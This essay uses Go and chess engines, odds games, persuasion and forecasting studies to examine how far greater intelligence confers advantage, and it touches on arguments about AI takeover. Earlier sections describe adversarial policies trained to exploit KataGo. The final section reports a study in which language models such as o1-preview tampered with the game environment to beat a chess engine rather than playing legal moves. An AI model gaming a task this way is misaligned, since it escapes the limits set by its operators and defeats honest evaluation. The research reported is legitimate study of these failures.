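In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its strength depends on how many steps of tree search, called visits, it makes before each move, and above about 128 visits it plays better than any human.

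Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could run the network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. The program started by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

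Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too early, exploiting the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. A simple rule against early passes stopped this attack completely. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and its estimate often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before it loses the whole ring.

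The attack also works against KataGo without the passing rule, even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions in which it had missed its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

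Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but the attacker is a very poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), implies a rating of about 5,120 for the same KataGo at 4,096 visits, compared with 3,877 for the strongest human on record. A 97.3% score against KataGo would put the attacker at about 5,750, and the amateurs who beat it higher still. A single rating per player can't represent this cycle, and the spinning-top picture would lead us to expect few cycles at this level of play.

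It also shows which question a rating leaves open. Write $s(o)$ for a program's expected score against opponent $o$, and $D$ for the usual mix of opponents. A rating depends on something like the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}[s(o)],$$

while an attacker looks for an opponent who brings the score close to the minimum, $\min_o s(o)$. For KataGo at 4,096 visits, the average against human players trying to win in the ordinary way is close to 100%. The minimum is at most 2.7%.

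### People can use the same trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then tried its strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A human professional with nine free moves would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

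Other players have since beaten several other top Go programs in this way, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. The attacking program transferred less well than the method. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

The contest was arguably unfair, because the attacker had a huge number of practice games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses, so 97.3% shouldn't be read as the attacker's skill at Go. But a human champion who kept losing to the same trick would notice and soon stop falling for it. KataGo lacks that ability, since it improves only when its developers train it again. The amateurs who beat the attacker also needed no special training to see what was happening to the ring.

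### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version making only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired network, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

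Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two more ambitious ones. In the first, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds, to expose the defender to many variations of the trick. The second used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's lead developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. A transformer can compare distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

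| Repair | New ring attack's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker had won 72% against the unrepaired program at ten million visits. Some of the new attacks also depended on the defender searching very little. One of them beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in 4% at 4,096.

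Finding new weaknesses still took less computing than training the defenders. The attacker that won 42% of its games used about a quarter as much computing as its target. Another used 6% as much and found the "gift attack", which doesn't involve a ring of stones. It induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing at the crucial moment. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it stops working at higher visit counts.

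Pelrine could also copy several of the new attacks. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try by making the ring bigger. He found the transformer the easiest target, even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about a mistake the copies also make. Training against more varied opponents might prevent this, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it.

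They also followed two networks through training and found that the networks lost more often to the original ring attacker as they got stronger. The attacker had learned to beat strong versions of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues had found that such attacks work poorly against early versions, so this result doesn't by itself show that strength makes programs fragile. Weaker versions can also have cruder faults. One from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Further training removed that fault but not the weakness to the ring attack, which a random player would never exploit.

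Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later made a network more resistant to the old attack by alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated chance of success was 24%, down from 70% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. The mixed network also won more ordinary games, so in this case strength and resistance to the attack improved together. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. Each of KataGo's earlier repairs had also looked good against the old attacker, so the 24% is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a new one.

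### Fortresses

A fortress is a chess position in which the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the other side can never break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to use them. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. People who have just learned chess can see this, yet Stockfish evaluates the position as a clear win for White.

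Stockfish misjudges a fortress because White still has the extra pieces in every position its search can reach, so every position gets a high value, and so does the starting one. The draw becomes official only under the fifty-move rule, once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish's evaluation stays wrong until that limit, a hundred turns away, comes within range of its search. A person can see that no White piece will ever get through, so they don't need to look that far ahead.

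Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on its network, reportedly does no better on such positions. The post's author also came across a fortress while solving a chess puzzle with a friend. Ten moves into the line Stockfish recommended, they found a draw that the engine had evaluated as a win.

One commenter said the fault has lasted because fortresses are so rare. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games in which the engine plays against itself, and detecting fortresses hasn't gained enough points to justify the extra code. The author replied that the problem goes deeper, since engines evaluate a position piece by piece while people grasp it as a whole. The commenter's explanation seems sufficient, and it means that a high rating can hide gaps in understanding, because developers who select changes by results will leave alone any misunderstanding that rarely affects them.

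The post's main argument is that this hardly matters. Stockfish is over 800 points ahead of the best human rating ever recorded, so Magnus Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in a hundred games against it, probably from two draws. An engine can therefore lack full understanding and still beat everyone. The author expects the same of an AI system that is better than people at nearly everything but fails some puzzles people find easy.

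The argument is sound for ordinary chess, but the KataGo results show that a blind spot is harmless only if opponents can't steer the game into it or gain little when they do. To use a fortress against Stockfish, a player must first survive long enough to build one, and then gains only a draw. KataGo's opponents could produce a ring in game after game, and it won them the game.

### What a missing queen should cost

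A strong chess player can give a weaker opponent odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Odds games can measure how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. One argument about the limits of superhuman play starts from this figure. If AlphaZero's strength is about 3500 and a queen is worth ten pawns, then without its queen it should play like someone rated

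$$3500 - 10 \times 200 = 1500.$$

A grandmaster rated 2500 would score over 99% against such a player. If a queen is worth nine pawns, as Shannon valued it, the effective rating is 1700 and the grandmaster still scores 99%.

Small handicaps fit this calculation fairly well. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down. If Komodo's normal strength was also around 3500, the handicap would reduce it to about 3100, still above any human.

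The weak step is assuming that a pawn is worth the same at every level of play. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, quotes Kaufman himself as saying that a handicap is worth less between weaker players. A knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2400, breaks even with players rated around 1800 when he gives them a knight, so at that level it is worth 600. Between average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because either child is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway. On this account, an advantage in resources helps skilled players most.

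### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal wanted to know what odds an ordinary player needs against a superhuman engine. He had Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in slower games, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on the international scale. His opponent was Stockfish 14 on Lichess's highest setting, with one second per move and an estimated rating of 3549. From an equal start, the Elo formula gave him less than one chance in a million.

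| Odds | Games | titotal's results | Equal-start rating with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | About 50 | 1 win, 1 draw | About 2750 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses | About 3550 |
| Queen | 10 | 1 loss | About 3900 |

He also tried a few games at knight odds and lost them all. The last column is his own estimate, based on small samples. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

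With an extra queen, he avoided complications and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By Shannon's piece values, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it stays in the corner through the opening. Until he could bring it out, he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms.

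titotal used the result to answer an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, who can expect to lose without knowing how. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, he argued, they might have an advantage in resources large enough to outweigh its intelligence, and a less intelligent AI that people controlled might help them win. He acknowledged that his games say very little about how large that advantage would have to be.

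But his figures imply that a queen is worth about 2,800 rating points to a player rated 1100, well above the 2,000 in the AlphaZero estimate. This is puzzling because Kaufman's account implies that a weak player should gain less from a handicap than a strong one. This might be because the Elo formula is unreliable over such large rating gaps, but a simpler explanation is that Stockfish plays badly without its queen.

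### An engine made for odds games

Stockfish's developers tune it for games that start with equal material. It almost never starts a game a queen down, and it chooses moves as though its opponent will find the best reply. Readers of titotal's post soon pointed out that an engine designed for odds games might do much better, and one suggested using the millions of human games online to teach such an engine what mistakes people make.

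LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero, has since tested this. Its developers adapted the network to play without a queen and trained it against a model of strong human players. They have made similar versions for other handicaps. In March 2025, Kaufman analysed their recent games on Lichess and estimated the blitz rating at which a human would break even when each side has five minutes plus three seconds per move.

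| Leela's missing piece | Break-even rating, Leela as White | Break-even rating, Leela as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | 2400 |
| Rook | 3050 | 3000 |
| Knight | 3200 | No estimate |

Kaufman estimated that Carlsen, whose Lichess rating was 3131, would lose a match at knight odds, and that perhaps the five best blitz players in the world could win one at rook odds. titotal found a report that a grandmaster scored 80% against Komodo at knight odds. The time limits may have differed, but the comparison suggests that an engine can gain a lot from preparing for the handicap.

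The time limit also matters a great deal. LeelaQueenOdds's Lichess rating ranges from about 2000 to 2900 depending on the limit, and people do better when they have longer to think. Even at 2000, it would be expected to score about 91% against a player rated 1600, which is titotal's rating in slower games. Playing with the same extra queen, titotal had scored about 90% against Stockfish. Another player, rated around 2100 on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on his first attempt, but said LeelaQueenOdds crushed him from positions that should have been easy wins.

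Kaufman put the break-even point at queen odds, with Leela as White, between 2300 and 2400 on the international scale. If Leela normally plays at about 3500, losing its queen lowers its rating by roughly 1,150 points, not the 2,000 estimated for AlphaZero. A grandmaster rated 2500 would still be the favourite, but with an expected score of about 70% instead of the more than 99% implied by a 2,000-point drop. Slower games would raise the grandmaster's expected score.

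titotal's games overstate how much an extra queen helps against a player who is good at odds chess. His general point still holds, because some handicap is always too large to overcome. An international master given queen odds should win more games than they lose, even in blitz, and no engine could win with only its king.

### Playing against a fallible opponent

Shannon's rule for choosing a move assumes that the opponent will find the strongest reply. This is safe in an equal position but leads to poor choices in a lost one. Suppose an engine playing without its queen has two moves. A quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning whatever the opponent does. A trap loses at once if the opponent finds the right reply and wins otherwise. Shannon's rule values the trap at zero, so the engine picks the quiet move even if the opponent would probably miss the right reply.

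If the opponent finds the right reply only 60% of the time, the trap wins 40% of games. The engine should then weight each reply by how likely it is. In the notation of Shannon's formula, with $p_{ij}$ as the chance that the opponent answers move $i$ with reply $j$, it should choose the move that achieves

$$\max_i \sum_j p_{ij}\, f(M_{ij}M_iP).$$

This works only if the probabilities are about right. Against someone who finds the correct reply 97% of the time, the trap wins 3% of games and the quiet move is better.

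Engines that choose moves by assuming perfect replies can play oddly when they are losing. In some endgames Stockfish sends its king far from the action because this delays checkmate by a few moves against best play. This makes the win much easier for a human who doesn't know how to force the mate, because the king can no longer help the defence.

Strong human players already know how to take advantage of weaker ones. Grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of about 2100 on chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He complicated positions, refused exchanges and relied on his opponents running short of time. Nakamura reportedly reached 2500 in a similar series. These games were a little easier than starting without a queen, because the sacrifice won a pawn and usually drew the enemy king out of safety.

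LeelaQueenOdds's success may not be due only to modelling the opponent. Its developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela predict weaker replies. With this setting, Leela played reasonable openings and no longer went along with exchanges. It began to beat grandmasters only after further training on odds positions, which changed what it had learned about those positions as well as its model of the opponent. Familiarity with the positions clearly matters to some extent. In early tests, Leela played sensibly without a rook and a knight but badly when missing just one bishop, perhaps because a missing bishop leaves an imbalance between light and dark squares that rarely arises in normal games.

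KataGo's developers used self-play to teach it some of this. In some training games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and the network is told about the difference whichever side it is playing. The side with more search learns to seek positions where the other is likely to go wrong, and the side with less learns to keep things simple. Because the same network plays both sides, it soon learns to counter its own tricks, which favours general strategies over memorised ones.

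The program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo relied on predicting a particular opponent's mistakes, as Leela did when it beat strong players after starting without a queen. This skill let the program beat KataGo even though the program loses to amateurs. Ordinary ratings capture little of this skill because they come from games in which both sides start level and most opponents are of similar strength.

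### What odds games show about skill and resources

Odds games show that skill can make up for a lack of resources up to a point, and that how much skill a given advantage is worth depends on the players. Against Leela, starting a queen up rather than a knight up is worth about 650 Lichess points to a strong human in blitz. When titotal was a child, queen odds gave him a chance against his father, who played in local tournaments, but he still often lost by blundering pieces.

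Go suggests that a rating gap can be a misleading guide to the resources needed to close it. In 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo received a handicap of only two stones and beat KataGo 2–1, apparently without using the ring trick. At 4,096 visits, the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was rated about 1,250 points above the best human on record. At that gap, the human would win about one in 1,300 games without a handicap. Three games are too few to establish how many rating points two stones are worth, and KataGo may have had different settings against Shin. But the smaller a player's errors, the less help the player needs to make up for them, and near perfect play a very small head start might be enough.

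These exchange rates hold only inside the rules. A chess player who starts without a queen can get one by promoting a pawn, but only by moving it across the board in full view of the opponent. They can't buy a queen, persuade an enemy bishop to change sides, bring in a friend's pieces or put off the game until they are stronger. A person or an AI system with fewer resources than its rivals might try all of these before any open conflict. These options could make intelligence matter more than it does in chess, but finding out how much more would require studying open environments.

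The rules limit the stronger side in other ways too. Players move in turn, so an engine that calculates a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move at a time. Both players can see every piece, so only the engine's plans are hidden. The human also knows from the first move that a contest is under way, who the opponent is and exactly how large the advantage is. This lets the human plan the whole game around exchanging pieces.

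## What changes when the environment is open

A shop owner whose umbrellas are missing has many options that chess would forbid, such as borrowing money, bringing in a friend or leaving a decision until the spring. These options also make her results harder to measure. A game supplies a list of moves, a full view of the state, an agreed score, easy retries and a fixed opponent. Measuring optimisation in bits requires estimating how likely an equally good outcome would have been without the optimiser, and that is hard when the environment lacks these features.

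### Counting bits in a shop

To score a shop's year of trading in bits, an observer first has to decide what the owner wanted. Suppose that a shop repeating last year's prices and orders would average £20,000 in profit, with a standard deviation of £10,000, and would keep all its regular customers one year in five, regardless of profit. One owner makes £30,000 but loses some regulars. Another makes £24,000 and keeps them all. If only profit matters, the first owner scores 2.7 bits and the second 1.5. If keeping all the regulars comes first and profit only breaks ties, the first scores 1.6 bits and the second 3.9.

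The rules of chess fix the ranking of outcomes in advance. A shop owner, her bank and her family may each rank the shop's outcomes differently, and her own ranking may change over the year, for example if she starts out wanting growth but later prefers to have Mondays off.

Even if everyone agrees to count only profit, the baseline makes a large difference.

| What replaces the owner | Average profit | Standard deviation | Bits for making £30,000 |
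|---|---|---|---|
| Random prices and orders | −£20,000 | £15,000 | 11.2 |
| Last year's prices and orders | £20,000 | £10,000 | 2.7 |
| A typical owner of a similar shop | £28,000 | £10,000 | 1.2 |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. A computer can play random chess moves a million times, but nobody would let a shop be run at random. The observer has to compare the shop with similar ones instead. If none of 1,000 similar shops did as well, the chance of doing so could still be as high as 0.3%, so the data can't establish more than about 8.4 bits.

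Hubinger's measure scores the owner's choices instead of her results, so it requires a list of options. Suppose her best option is to start selling coffee. On a list of ten options, choosing it scores 3.3 bits. If "cut the price of umbrellas" is replaced with 500 possible prices, the same choice scores 9.0 bits. If nobody in the trade had ever thought of selling coffee, a baseline drawn from what owners usually do gives it zero probability, and the score becomes infinite.

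The owner's view of the shop is also incomplete. She may order too few umbrellas because the ledger lists twelve when the shelf holds only nine, so a sensible decision can lead to a poor result. An hour spent counting stock adds no bits directly, although it might be the most useful hour of her week. The observer has a similar problem. If two regulars have stopped coming without giving a reason, the observer can't tell whether the owner has lost them or they are on holiday, so doesn't know which outcome to score.

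Other people react to what she does, too. If her umbrellas sell well, the newsagent across the street may start stocking them. The baseline owner, who sells few umbrellas, would not have provoked this. Her success therefore gives her a harder opponent than the baseline owner faces, which lowers her score in bits.

### Luck and money

Suppose one owner is good enough to make £5,000 a year more than another on average, while luck adds a standard deviation of £10,000 to each owner's profit. The better owner then earns more in about 64% of years, which matches the share of points a chess player gets with a 100-point Elo lead. Two chess engines can play enough games in an afternoon to reveal that lead, but it would take about 22 years for the better owner to have a 95% chance of being ahead in total profit.

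Slow and noisy results also make it harder to become skilled. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Chess masters and weather forecasters were among the good performers, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts were among the bad. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may never find out.

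Machines that learn by trial and error face the same difficulty more severely. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system must complete 100 steps to reach a reward it can learn from, only about 0.6% of attempts succeed. Unlike a chess program, the shop can't go back and try again.

Money is easier to allow for than luck, at least in theory. The baseline owner should start with the same savings, lease and location, just as a replacement chess player takes over the same pieces. Duplicate bridge equalises the starting conditions by giving several pairs the same cards. A chain of shops could come close by rotating its managers between branches.

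Jaegle (2022) doubts that such a comparison would isolate the manager's own ability. On this view, which Jaegle calls extended intelligence, the disposition to perform tasks well belongs to an agent together with its context, and the agent's performance generally changes when the context does. A manager who is excellent with a loyal staff and a good supplier may be ordinary without them. Rotating the managers would still show who does well across that chain's branches, but it would not give a single figure for managerial skill that holds everywhere, just as odds chess does not give a queen one value for every pair of players.

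### Does long-range planning pay?

People disagree about how much more a more intelligent agent could achieve in open environments. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that most of the gains from greater intelligence come on short-term tasks. They count both winning a chess game and designing a bridge as short-term, the latter because people can judge the finished design on its own merits. They consider a ten-year company strategy long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

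They expect extra skill to matter less as the horizon grows. A complex weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a date far ahead neither does much better than the seasonal average. They also cite Swedish army test scores for men. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while mayors averaged 6.2 and heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

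The Swedish scores support the argument less well than they seem to. Average scores rose with company size, from 5.8 for heads of the smallest firms to 6.2 for heads of medium-sized ones, even though running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans. The scores also come from a narrow human range, so they are weak evidence of how a mind far outside that range would do.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a more rigorous reason to expect limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by $\varepsilon$, errors grow at rate $\lambda$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for a time

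$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a forecast's errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by only 6.6 days. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson, who wrote for the research project AI Impacts, think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. They add that averages and other patterns often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

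A planner can often do without the prediction. The shop's owner can't know in March whether June will be wet, but she can find a supplier who delivers in two days and order umbrellas when it starts to rain. Chaos therefore limits plans that depend on a long chain of exact forecasts more than it limits the ability to reach a goal. The best plans in an unpredictable world may be those that allow for frequent correction, and a more intelligent planner could still be better at devising them.

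The existence of a limit also does not show that people are close to it, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that the best forecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. Most people were therefore well short of whatever limit applied over those periods.

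Barak and Edelman also argue that people will have AI tools for engineering, security and analysis, so the relevant contest is between people with such tools and an AI system that sets its own long-term strategy. They imagine two firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If extra intelligence does little to improve strategy, the second firm has no decisive advantage.

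Chess is an awkward precedent for this. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that by about 2013 the human had stopped being useful. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that tournaments for such teams seem to have disappeared. A human chief executive could also stop being useful if strategy resembles chess. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the claim about long horizons, and good tools alone don't keep a person useful.

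### A wider choice of moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a stronger mind gains more from a complicated and poorly understood environment than from a simple one, because it can find moves that its opponents don't know are possible. A grandmaster playing Stockfish, by contrast, knows every legal move Stockfish could make.

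*Steering systems*, a post on the same side of the dispute, argues that the laws of physics permit far more than the rules of chess do. For example, someone with only a computer and an internet connection can get a remote job, earn money and pay other people to build a house. The post describes a hypothetical AI system that starts with control of a web browser and searches through plans of this kind. It suggests that the really dangerous plans may need abilities only slightly beyond human ones, but presents this as an intuition and acknowledges that others have the opposite one.

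A simple model shows how the two sides' arguments fit together. Suppose the values of the available options follow a bell curve, and a planner picks the one that it predicts will turn out best. On average, that option's true value is

$$r \times m_n$$

standard deviations above the average option, where $r$ is the correlation between the planner's predictions and the actual results, and $m_n$ is the expected height of the best of $n$ options. For 30 options $m_n$ is about 2.0, and for a million it is about 4.9. A planner with a correlation of 0.9 and 30 options gains 1.8 standard deviations. One with a correlation of 0.3 and a million options gains only 1.5.

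A wide choice is therefore worth little to a planner who can't predict which options will work, and chaos lowers $r$ for everyone. But for any given $r$, more options mean a larger gain, and a planner who predicts better gains more when options are added. The shape of the curve matters even more. If a few rare options are enormously better than the rest, as inventions sometimes are, the best of a million could be worth over a hundred times as much as the best of 30. The more such options the world contains, the stronger Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is relative to Barak and Edelman's.

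*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It won by doing familiar things more consistently, such as controlling the centre and restricting the opponent's pieces, and it found no secret shortcuts. The post predicts that a superintelligent designer of power plants would work in much the same way, by running simulations and experiments on known ideas. A reader replied that richer games leave more for a stronger player to find, as in the progression from noughts and crosses to chess to Go. Three games can't show how far that trend continues outside games.

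### Persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that machines far outperform people at chess, and attribute this mainly to speed. They think that in many other areas events are so random that people already perform close to the limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

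*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The results are relative to those from a chat about a neutral subject.

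| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

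Speed and volume seem to explain most of the lead. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

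This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is a machine's main advantage, but it undermines their distinction between chess and persuasion. A person in a text conversation can't slow the AI down any more than a chess player can slow down Stockfish's search. It also counts against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that extra intelligence would help much with social manipulation and compared it to talking a dog out of a bone.

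Whether it refutes the exact prediction is less clear. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more. These are tiny sums, and many people want to give to charity anyway, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could persuade someone to give up their savings.

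Most of the effect also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman's view of horizons would predict. However, the study did not test the contest they prefer, between an AI and a person with AI help, because the debaters had AI coaching beforehand but wrote their messages alone.

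These conversations were also more like a game than most persuasion is. Participants had agreed to take part, talked to a stranger for at most ten turns, and gave their opinion as a number at the end. A political campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents will respond.

### Forecasting

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that as of February 2026 the team of professional forecasters had beaten the AI bots in every comparison. That month, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

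The Forecasting Research Institute found that by July AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times.

The evidence shows that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but not that it has clearly passed them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains that parity on ForecastBench means the difference was too small to detect statistically. It also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, since the tournaments weren't strict head-to-head contests. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that many of the benchmark's questions are about subjects such as interest rates and temperatures, where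 plentiful past data favours machines. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, though by a much smaller margin than when they made it. Whether it keeps holding depends on how much better than people a forecaster can be. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes three rough estimates. One uses chess, where engines can now give a top player a handicap worth about 2.4 pawns, to gauge how far the best people might fall short of the limit in other fields. For events that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, the post estimates that the best possible AI would on average give a probability between 54% and 62%.

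An average gain of 4 to 12 percentage points understates how useful the better forecasts could be. Suppose the market gives even odds on a set of questions, while an AI gives half of them a 64% chance and the other half 36%, and the AI's probabilities are accurate. Its forecasts for the events that do happen average 54%, a gain of only 4 points, but anyone betting on its favoured side at the market's odds would win 64% of the time. With a 12-point gain, they would win about 75% of the time. An agent that made many decisions could therefore gain a great deal from better forecasts, even if most uncertainty is irreducible.

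Some AI forecasters already claim large profits. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* presents similar claims as credible, though it notes that luck may have helped. Profits are a better test than they may seem because they measure a forecaster against the market's other traders. But this developer drew attention because of the high return, and many others may have used similar methods and lost their stakes.

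Someone choosing between actions needs to forecast the result of each one, which is a different kind of forecast from those these tournaments score. The shop's owner, for example, needs to know how her takings if she raises prices would compare with her takings if she doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters at these questions in 2026. In the model of choosing among options, the correlation $r$ depends on how well a system forecasts the results of different actions, so a good tournament result may overstate how well it can plan.

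### When a model changes the game

A chess match between programs can be an open environment if a player has access to the computer that runs the game. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several language models this access and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes did this without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

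Yudkowsky's imaginary Kasparov, who kicks the computer off the table, wins in the same way. The rules of chess define which moves are legal, but they don't prevent anyone from doing something else. In an ordinary engine match, the software enforces the rules by accepting only legal moves. Stockfish would keep to them however strong it became, because it can only produce legal moves. The language models had the same board and opponent but a wider set of actions, so they were not limited to legal moves.

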